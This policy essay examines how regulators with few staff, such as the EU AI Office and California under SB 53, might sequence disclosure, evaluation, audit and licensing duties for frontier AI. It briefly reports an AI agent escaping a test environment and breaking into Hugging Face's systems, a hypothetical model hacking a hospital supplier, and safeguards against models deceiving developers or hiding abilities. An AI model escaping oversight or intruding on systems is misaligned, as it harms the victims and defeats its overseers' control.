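# Sequencing AI Safety Requirements Under Limited Regulatory Capacity

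## What regulators can require and what limits them

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that supply these models in the European Union have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, testing a model or ordering a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The unit responsible for the technical work had about 36 people when these powers took effect.

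Governments can require many things of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but an agency of a few dozen people cannot administer all of those requirements well at once. Most governments that want to make advanced AI safer will therefore have to sequence their requirements, which means choosing which ones to enact, bring into force or actively enforce first. The constraint is limited regulatory capacity, where capacity means the staff, technical expertise, money, legal powers and usable standards a regulator has for making and enforcing rules.

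### Counting the AI Office

Published figures for the office's size run from 35 to 160, mostly because they count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 as the size of the evaluation unit, presumably meaning the AI Safety unit. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who put the AI Safety unit at 38 people, the Regulation and Compliance unit at 34 and the whole office at 145. The European Commission lists the other four units as covering robotics, innovation policy, "societal good" and health, so the 145 is a poor guide to how many people supervise models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff across the two units that do. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told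 Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which would fit the size of either unit alone.

The "38 additional staff" in many reports are separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Under it, the office would supervise AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, supervise AI inside very large online platforms, and run a sandbox, a controlled setting where companies try out products under a regulator's eye. According to the financial statement in the version that the Council of the EU published, this new work would take 53 full-time posts. The office would fill 15 by moving existing staff and would need 38 new ones. On the eve of enforcement, AP described the 38 as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they still depended on the EU's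 2027 budget, and Politis that about 40 positions would open during 2027. The estimate covers only the additional duties, so the new posts were not meant to relieve the staff who oversee the models.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the supervision of general-purpose models should have at least 160 staff by 2030, and the Swedish business site Dagens PS writes that the job probably needs more than 150. Both figures cover only that supervision, so they should be compared with the 36 or the 71, not the 145. The office's own earlier target of about 160 was for its entire staff. In autumn 2025 it employed more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By then Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament,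 had asked for 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

### Six instruments

A disclosure requirement obliges a company to publish information or give it to a regulator. The information might be a safety plan or an account of how the company trained and tested a model. For instance, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training.

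Registration requires providers to tell an authority that a model exists or that they plan to train one. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission when training takes more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that governments had no way to verify whether anyone was training a large model, so a register of this kind lists only the companies that come forward.

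Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events within a set time. The duty takes effect only after such an event occurs, and its usefulness depends heavily on which events count.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The developer, the regulator or a specialist hired by either can run it. Under the AI Act, developers must test the models that carry the largest risks, and the AI Office may run its own tests where a company's documents leave questions open.

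In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines whether the developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor mostly examines the company and may check whether it ran the evaluations it reported.

Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority permits it, so a product stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. The AI Act has no general licensing requirement for models, although the AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn after release. The Act's closest equivalent to a licence is the assessment that certain high-risk AI systems must pass before sale.

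Suppose an imaginary company, Tarn, trains a model and all six requirements apply. In January, when the training run crosses the threshold, Tarn registers the names of the company and the model, the amount of computation, and a contact. The regulator then knows whom to contact, but not whether the model is dangerous. In May, Tarn submits its safety plan and a long report on the model, whose wording and contents it chose itself. It also submits evaluation results, which might show that the model broke into six of ten simulated company networks with its safeguards switched off. These results are the first evidence about the model itself, though how much weight they deserve depends on who ran the test and how hard they tried. To produce its own figure, the regulator needs access to the model, engineers who can use that access, and probably a few weeks.

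The auditor's report arrives in June. Tarn had promised in its safety plan to repeat the network test after every major change to the model, but the auditor found from the logs that Tarn made two such changes and repeated the test only once. A regulator reading only the plan would have had no reason to suspect this. If Tarn also needs a licence, all these documents become part of its application, and the regulator must approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. The regulator approves it. In September a customer's software agent, running on the model, breaks into a hospital supplier's server, and within a few days the regulator receives an incident report giving the time, the damage and Tarn's response. This is the regulator's first information about how the model behaves in real use, and it arrives after the harm has been done.

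### What runs short

Staffing is the obvious limit. When the Commission estimated the cost of the office's new duties, it noted that existing employees were fully occupied with implementing the AI Act, so it could fill only 15 of the 53 posts internally.

An agency with money and vacancies can still fail to hire people who understand how companies train models. Transformer found the AI Office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and hiring took months, during which candidates accepted other jobs. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a European Commission press release from the end of July 2026, reports the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro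 Abate. Most of the safety unit do, however, have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to the Commission's reply to a parliamentary question, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Transformer compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. By August 2025 the institute had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. It was also allowed to pay above civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. But it enforces no law, so it can put all its effort into studying models.

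In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode was close to a textbook case of the risks that the AI Act covers, and OpenAI's duties under the Act had applied for almost a year. But until 2 August, as Christoph explains, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally. It could ask OpenAI for documents but had no legal power to compel an answer.

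The last component, usable standards, gets too little attention. Laws on AI are full of terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and inspectors need an agreed document that turns these into requirements they can check. Most of these documents were late for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose among applicants. The Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay enforcement for that reason. As an association of technology companies, the alliance has an interest in delay, but EU legislators accepted the substance of its complaint and postponed the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues had found a similar gap for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols, but no evaluation existed for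 a wide range of risks.

A regulator cannot make up for one of these shortages by having more of something else. Another fifty lawyers would not have helped against OpenAI in July, and the power to fine is of little use when nobody can say what compliance requires.

### When the costs fall, and on whom

An agency bears the start-up cost of a requirement before it receives the first document. It has to write forms and guidance, build a secure channel for filings, recruit staff, and settle its procedures. The running cost recurs with every model, every incident or every year, and is easy to underestimate. In the financial statement for the AI Office's new duties, the Commission entered €4.1 million for 2026 and €7.7 million for 2027, the start-up period, and €8.2 million, apparently per year, for full operation after that. The cost does not fall after the start-up period because most of it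 is salaries.

How much work the agency must do, and when, differs by instrument. To register Tarn, the agency needs to set up a database and then spend a few minutes on each entry. Disclosures take little effort to receive but a long time to read, though a short-handed agency can put off reading them for a month. It can't do the same with a licence application, because that would delay Tarn's product, and it can't safely do so with an incident report, because the incident may still be going on.

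A government can also move work out of the agency. Under the AI Act, developers already do most of the work, since they write the documents and run the first tests. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent scientists to help with its share. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it also wants to draw on a pool of specialised AI safety firms. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so outsiders do part of the work of detecting problems. Under the November 2025 proposal, the Commission would assess certain high-risk systems before sale or delegate the task to private assessment bodies, and the provider would pay in either case.

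It is uncertain how much outside assessments would help a small staff. Agency staff must still judge whether a report is credible, which takes much the same expertise as writing one. Christoph also judges the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models to be even thinner than the AI Office's own unit. And although providers would pay for assessments, the EU budget would fund all 38 new posts, according to the Commission's statement.

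### Three decisions about order

People who discuss which AI safety requirements should come first are often talking about different decisions. A legislature decides which requirements to enact first. The legislature, or a body it delegates to, decides when each enacted rule starts to apply. An agency with more rules in force than it can handle decides, week by week, which to enforce first.

The EU enacted nearly all of its requirements together, in one Act in 2024, but scheduled them to apply in stages, with bans on certain practices first, duties for general-purpose models next and the high-risk rules late. That schedule could still change after enactment. According to the European Parliament (2026), its members approved the amendments containing the high-risk delay on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before those rules were due to apply. The duties of model providers bound them for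 a year before anyone could punish a breach. In that year the AI Office received notifications from companies and talked with them about their practices. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls such talks the office's "first tool of choice" and expected them to intensify after August.

Different parts of regulatory capacity matter at each level. Missing standards are a reason to delay the date a rule applies, as the EU did. A staff shortage mostly affects enforcement. Enforcement choices are also the easiest to reverse, because an agency can move staff between files without a parliament's approval.

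In the summer of 2026, the argument in Brussels was almost entirely about this last level, and it continued until the office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Touzet wanted the few enforcement staff to concentrate on the small number of companies with the most capable models, possibly starting with cyber risks. Christoph discussed sending routine requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, to find gaps before they became habits. Bertuzzi reports that Voss hoped the office would follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the office against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. Her position partly conflicts with Touzet's because the office has a staff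 of 70. But Touzet was mainly choosing among companies and Lazaro Cabrera among risks, and the office could ask a handful of developers about the whole range of risks.

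## Choosing a first set of requirements under a staff limit

Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on a few companies and Lazaro Cabrera wanted it to keep every kind of risk in view, but neither proposal came with a way to weigh it against the other. An economist would treat the choice as an optimisation problem. The regulator lists the requirements it might adopt and estimates how many staff each one takes. It also estimates V(S), the value of having a particular set S of requirements in force, which is the harm the set prevents minus the burden it puts on companies and the public. It then looks for

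the set S with the largest V(S), provided that c(S) ≤ C,

where c(S) is the number of staff the whole set takes and C is the number the regulator has. Legal powers and usable standards work more like switches than like quantities in this picture, since extra staff can't make up for their absence.

V has to cover whole sets because the value of one requirement depends on which others are in force. Two requirements A and B are complements if

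V(A,B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none) > 0

and substitutes if the same expression is negative. V(none), the value of having neither, is normally zero. The expression compares what B adds when A is already in force with what B adds alone. Tarn's auditor could catch the skipped test only because the company had promised it in a safety plan, so plans and audits look like complements. If the regulator and a contractor both test the same model for hacking ability, the second test will probably add less than the first, which makes the two tests substitutes. These are guesses from the design of the duties, and measurement can contradict them.

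### Value per staff member

A busy agency will probably adopt the requirement that offers the most value per unit of staff time, work out what each of the others would now add, and repeat until no staff are left. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm, and it works reasonably well when the requirements are substitutes.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, gave the classic guarantee for picking the item that adds most at every step. Their problem was slightly simpler than a regulator's because it limited the number of items to K instead of setting a budget. The method achieves at least 1 − ((K−1)/K)^K of the best possible value, which is 75% for two items, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. Alexanderian, in *A brief note on approximate optimization of submodular functions*, lists the remaining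 conditions. The empty set must be worth zero, adding an item must never lower the total, and V must be submodular, which means that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Submodularity therefore rules out complements. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved that no method with similarly little computation can guarantee more.

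The formula follows because, without complements, the items in the best set can't add more together to the agency's current choice than the sum of what each would add separately. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/K of the gap between the current total and the best possible one, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After K rounds, no more than ((K−1)/K)^K of the original gap is left.

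Real requirements need different numbers of staff, and that alone means the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that registration takes one person and is worth 2, that licensing takes eight people and is worth 8, and that the agency has eight people. Registration is worth more per person, so the agency adopts it first, has too few people left for licensing, and ends up with 2 instead of 8. An easy fix is to compare the set chosen this way with the most valuable single requirement the agency can staff, and take whichever is worth more. When the value of a set is the sum of its requirements' values, this always yields at least half of the best possible total.

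When requirements complement each other, choosing them one at a time guarantees no minimum share of the best achievable value. For example, two requirements might be worth nothing apart and 100 together, while a third is worth 1 in any combination. An agency with room for two would choose the third first, because the others appear worthless on their own, and end up with a total value of 1 instead of 100.

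### Three requirements and eight staff

The figures in the following example are invented. "Reporting" stands for a duty to file safety information that an auditor could later check.

| Requirements in force | Staff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 6 |
| Audits | 4 | 2 |
| Reporting and evaluations | 8 | 9 |
| Reporting and audits | 7 | 13 |

Reporting and evaluations are independent, since 9 − 3 − 6 = 0. Reporting and audits are strong complements, since 13 − 3 − 2 = 8.

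An agency with eight staff that follows the ratio rule chooses evaluations first, because they add 1.2 per person, compared with 1 for reporting and 0.5 for audits. That leaves three people, enough for reporting, and the total is 9. Reporting and audits together would have given 13 and left one person free. The rule misses this pair because it rates audits on their own, but once reporting is in force, audits add 10 for four people, or 2.5 per person. Recalculating the ratios after choosing evaluations doesn't help, because audits need four people and only three are left.

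Now suppose that the agency has five staff in the first year and eight in the second, and that it cannot repeal a requirement. If it starts with reporting, it gets 3 points in the first year and 13 in the second, when it adds audits, for a total of 16. If it starts with evaluations, it gets 6 points in the first year, but in the second it has enough staff to add only reporting and gets 9, for a total of 15. Starting with reporting therefore gives the higher total, even though it gives less in the first year.

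The result is fragile because the margin is so small. If x is the value of reporting with audits, starting with reporting yields 3 + x and starting with evaluations yields 15, so the order flips if x falls below 12. An error of less than a tenth in the estimate of x would be enough to flip it, and nobody can estimate the value of an AI safety rule that precisely. The time horizon also matters. A minister who expects to be out of office in a year has a reason to prefer evaluations. With a third year at eight staff, reporting first leads by 29 to 24, and x would have to fall below 10.5 to reverse the order.

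I don't expect any regulator to run this calculation with real figures, but its structure is still useful. Six instruments can form only 64 sets, so an agency can compare every set within its staff limit without a computational shortcut. However, it doesn't have the values needed for the comparison. If it ignores interactions among three or more instruments, it needs 21 estimates, six for the single instruments and fifteen for the pairs. Most of the effort should probably go into the few pairs that could plausibly change the first step.

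### Why enforcement spread thin fails

An agency can also impose more duties than its staff can handle, checking each one only occasionally. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, explain why this tends to go badly. When an authority can punish only a few violations, every violator makes punishment less likely for the rest. The same people under the same authority may therefore end up with either nearly everyone complying or hardly anyone.

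Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) gives a two-person version. Complying costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish one violation per round. A lone violator is certain to pay $15, but if both violate, each has an even chance of punishment, so violating has an expected cost of $7.50 and is cheaper than complying. Al moves first and violates because he foresees that Bob will copy him, which Bob does. If the authority instead announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too. The authority punishes nobody and needs no extra capacity. Kleiman calls the larger version "dynamic concentration", in which the authority focuses on one group until its behaviour improves, then uses the freed capacity to widen the group.

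Kleiman wrote mostly about crime, but *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) finds the same two states in a model of firms facing a regulator with a limited budget for prosecutions. Firms sometimes break a rule by mistake, and enough simultaneous mistakes can tip a whole industry from compliance into violation. A warning before prosecution makes that much less likely, because firms that made a mistake can correct it without using up the regulator's budget.

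The authority can see Al's violation. An AI regulator can see at once that a company has published no safety plan, but it has to inspect the company to find out whether it repeated a test. In another invented example, an agency can make three checks a year on five developers, each of which has the same two duties. Each duty costs a developer 3.5 to meet, and a check that finds a breach leads to a fine of 10. There are ten combinations of developer and duty, so three checks spread at random give each a 30% chance of inspection. The expected fine is 3, which is less than the cost of complying, so no developer complies with either duty. If the agency announces that all three checks will fall on the first duty, the chance of inspection for that duty rises to 60% and the expected fine to 6, so all five developers comply with it.

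Suppose that once a developer has built the necessary process, maintaining it costs 1 a year. In the second year, one check is enough to enforce the first duty, because a 20% chance of a fine of 10 makes the expected fine 2. The regulator can use the other two checks on the second duty, where a 40% chance makes the expected fine 4, just above the 3.5 that compliance costs. All five developers now meet both duties, with the same three checks a year. Without the fall in cost from 3.5 to 1, the first duty would still need two checks, and the one left over would not be enough to enforce the second.

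The agency can concentrate its checks more than it needs to. In the first year, it could instead check both duties at four developers and ignore the fifth. Three checks across eight combinations give an expected fine of 3.75, so developers would meet eight of the ten obligations rather than five. But the agency would have to tell one frontier developer that nobody would inspect it for a year, which would be hard to defend. With a fourth check, or a fine of 12, the agency could enforce both duties at all five developers.

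Experiments support the use of priorities, though less strongly than the theory suggests. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, ran a laboratory game in which players owed tax and the authority could audit only some of them. Players paid more when audits followed a known order than when they were random, but less than the theory predicted, and random audits did not reliably lead to mass refusal. Priorities also work less well when some people can't pay, because those people use up audits. If the authority can audit a share α of the players and each has a probability q of being unable to pay, only about the first α/q of the queue has reason to pay. With audits for 5% of players and 20% unable to pay, that is a quarter of the queue. An AI duty that some developers cannot yet meet, because no adequate test exists, would use up an agency's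 capacity in the same way.

Three of the same economists then tested the idea in a district of Lima (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024, *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*). The district could seize money from roughly 400 bank accounts a month, and 13,432 owners were behind on their property tax. In half of the trial, it followed its usual method of threatening most debtors at once. In the other half, it gave small groups a firm deadline, averaging six weeks, and moved on to the next group as people paid. Over five months, the second method brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after a correction for a few large payments, with almost the same number of seizures (533 against 531). Debtors who learned they were at the back of the queue became slightly less likely to pay.

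That last result matters for AI because companies can infer from an announced priority what the agency will not be checking. In Lima, delay did the district little harm because it still received the money. But an AI developer that neglects the second duty for a year may release a dangerous model in the meantime.

### Where inspections do most good

An agency that concentrates its checks still has to choose their targets. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of more inspections without better targeting. They worked with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same title. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random.

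In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the economists estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

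The inspectors achieved this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. So the study supports both giving inspectors discretion and collecting data that would help them use it. It doesn't test Kleiman's argument directly, because the gain came from finding the worst plants, not from making threats credible.

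In the United States, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme inspected workplaces with high injury rates. Where a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces at random, which created a natural experiment. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, they also estimate that the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if OSHA had chosen the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well.

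The basic effect may not be as large as 9%. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, the economists' prespecified analysis put the fall at 4% per inspected workplace, or 0.8 injuries, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. That estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that inspectors visited in the following three years. The finding about targeting rests on a simulation, and the study does not show any agency achieving the doubling in practice.

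The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same economists, explains why a bad record is a poor guide to where to inspect. A workplace with many past injuries may have since fixed its hazards, and one that remains dangerous may not respond to an inspection. The regulator should consider how much harm a visit would prevent. Similarly, the AI company with the most dangerous model may not be the one that would change its practices most if the office intervened, a distinction Touzet's proposal does not make. The OSHA result is somewhat reassuring, since ranking by expected harm captured most of the available gain.

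The method will not transfer to frontier AI soon. OSHA could predict injuries because it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year, as Johnson and colleagues describe in their appendix. A few frontier developers with a handful of serious incidents provide too little data to train a model, so an AI regulator will depend on its staff's judgement, as the inspectors in Gujarat did. The appendix also shows that OSHA's targeting depended on employers' duty to report their injury figures. Employers had a motive to under-report, since high figures attracted inspectors, so OSHA compared a random sample of their answers with their own logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers.

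### Learning before fixing the rules

A regulator that is new to frontier AI doesn't know V, and part of the value of its first step is what it learns. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue for starting with broad principles for this reason. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe the exact protocol for a dangerous-capability test. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers do this, and urgently build regulatory capacity. More detailed rules would follow as good practice emerges. Some duties can be specific from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

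Schuett and colleagues base the case for starting with principles on several assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they need supervision. Regulators have little expertise or information, but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. The companies are also rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that detailed rules may be the better start where adequate safety measures already exist, where universities or others can develop them as well as companies can, or where legal certainty is a main aim. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and moved towards principles later.

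This argument is weakest when an agency has few staff. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles take more resources to enforce, and they suggest stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Suppose a detailed rule takes six staff-years to write and one person to enforce, while a principle takes one staff-year to write and three people to enforce. The rule takes less staff time overall only if it lasts more than two and a half years, so if the technology overtakes it after two, the principle was the better choice. But an agency with only two people to spare can't enforce the principle at all. Such an agency has to build capacity before it adopts principles, or at least alongside them, and the rules it can already write deserve more weight than Schuett and colleagues give them.

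A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It is one way to turn a principle into something a regulator can examine, and because the developer writes it, it shifts work out of the agency. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) value the format because developers can choose the methods that suit the system. They also warn that regulators need the capacity to review safety cases, and they report criticism from other industries that the cases can give false assurance. They therefore advise governments to fund research, support independent reviewers and encourage companies to produce safety cases now, and to consider using the cases to judge compliance with regulation later.

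*Certified Safe* (2024) applies similar staging to licensing. It proposes a system, modelled on aircraft certification, that would require developers to get permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. Three tasks are urgent because the later system can't work without them: better evaluation techniques, a first specification of what makes a model ready for release, and ways to track and detect the use of computing power. Four others can wait until licensing begins: research on keeping the regulatory burden low, stronger protection for whistleblowers, a better filter than computing power for deciding which models to cover, and security at the regulator. Most of the urgent work is useful even if licensing is never introduced, so it is a comparatively safe place to start.

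*Certified Safe* uses the history of drug regulation to show how long a first set of requirements can last. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. But it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug and did not let the agency check whether drugs worked. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

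The example with reporting, evaluations and audits shows how much an agency can lose when it can't repeal a requirement. If the agency could repeal freely, it would adopt evaluations in the first year, for a benefit of 6, and replace them with reporting and audits in the second, for a benefit of 13. Its total would be 19, compared with 16 when repeal is impossible. Starting with evaluations remains the best plan as long as undoing them reduces the total by less than 3, counting new legislation, retraining and the companies' wasted preparations.

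Keeping options open can also mean giving up value in the first year. Suppose that repeal is impossible and that the agency will learn only after the first year whether reporting and audits together are worth 13 or just 5, the sum of their separate values. Starting with reporting sacrifices 3 points in the first year. If the pair turns out to be worth 13, the agency gains 4 points in the second year, because it gets 13 instead of 9. Starting with reporting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of that outcome is above three in four. An agency with weak evidence that two requirements are complements should take the better immediate return, even though that rules out adopting the pair later.

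Making every rule easy to repeal would avoid this dilemma but weaken enforcement. The five developers kept meeting the first duty under a single annual check because they had already paid to build a lasting process. A company that expects the duty to be repealed next year has much less reason to build one.

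## Disclosure and registration

A regulator that can't yet tell which requirements are most valuable has a reason to start with those that give it information. This argument has three premises: developers know much more than regulators about what their models can do, a duty to disclose requires few government staff, and what the regulator learns will improve its later rules.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, cites an expert group convened by the state's governor. The group argued that AI companies have the fullest information about their models' risks, and that policy made without it will be worse. It compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

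*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, presents an early version of the whole argument. It names three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators "visibility", and ways of enforcing the standards. Disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection would provide this visibility, which would help regulators choose their targets and tools. But the paper treats all three blocks as necessary and does not propose finishing one before starting the next.

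In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hold off on heavy regulation while preparing for it by building institutions, gathering information and writing definitions that officials can update quickly. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that it will eventually need some governing. Their fifth assumption, that capacity takes a long time to build, matters most to their argument, because without it a government could wait to prepare.

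Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear the cost. That is less of an advantage for a government whose scarcest resource is its own expert staff. They also believe almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome would be worth its cost, which doesn't help a small agency decide what to do first.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts the information-first approach into law. The legislature passed it after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates,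 exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone |
| Basic facts about each released model | All frontier developers | Anyone |
| Summary of each released model's risk assessments | Large developers | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

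The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the possibility that a model evades oversight. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

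The report on each model is due by the day of release. The basic version is brief, with items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers add the results of their risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved. A company can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

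The company sends its summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a document, for making a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, or for breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Even for the smallest company the clause covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% would come to $15 million for the same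 company.

### Outsiders as inspectors

Because the framework and the model reports are public, anyone can compare what a company promised with what it reports having done. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so within about a week of OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as high capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

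According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. If it had not, the company would have broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

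OpenAI denied it, saying the safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's report. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

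The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and had announced no decision on the complaint by early December 2026. The issue came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The first carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, which may explain why the state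 built its case on older laws.

The Midas Project's complaint cost California nothing, and it identified a specific discrepancy faster than a small agency probably would have. But the watchdog could not settle the matter. To find out whether the model worked autonomously, it would have needed access to the model and a better test than OpenAI had. It was up to the Attorney General and a court to decide what the framework meant.

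### Reading and verifying

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in the United States. It considers whether each is technically feasible and whether the government has the capacity to carry it out. Disclosure has trouble on both counts, because a rule may require information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs expertise to know what to ask for and to verify the answers.

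The analysis by Guha and colleagues gives little reason to prefer licensing or auditing as a first step. Licensing needs standards that hold across very different uses of a model. Auditing depends on the independence of the auditors, and Guha and colleagues knew of no federal agency with the position or resources to conduct AI audits itself. In the preprint, they advise policymakers to focus on interventions that reduce the gap in knowledge about emerging risks, such as adverse event reporting. They accept the first premise but reject the second, at least for a regulator that intends to check what it receives.

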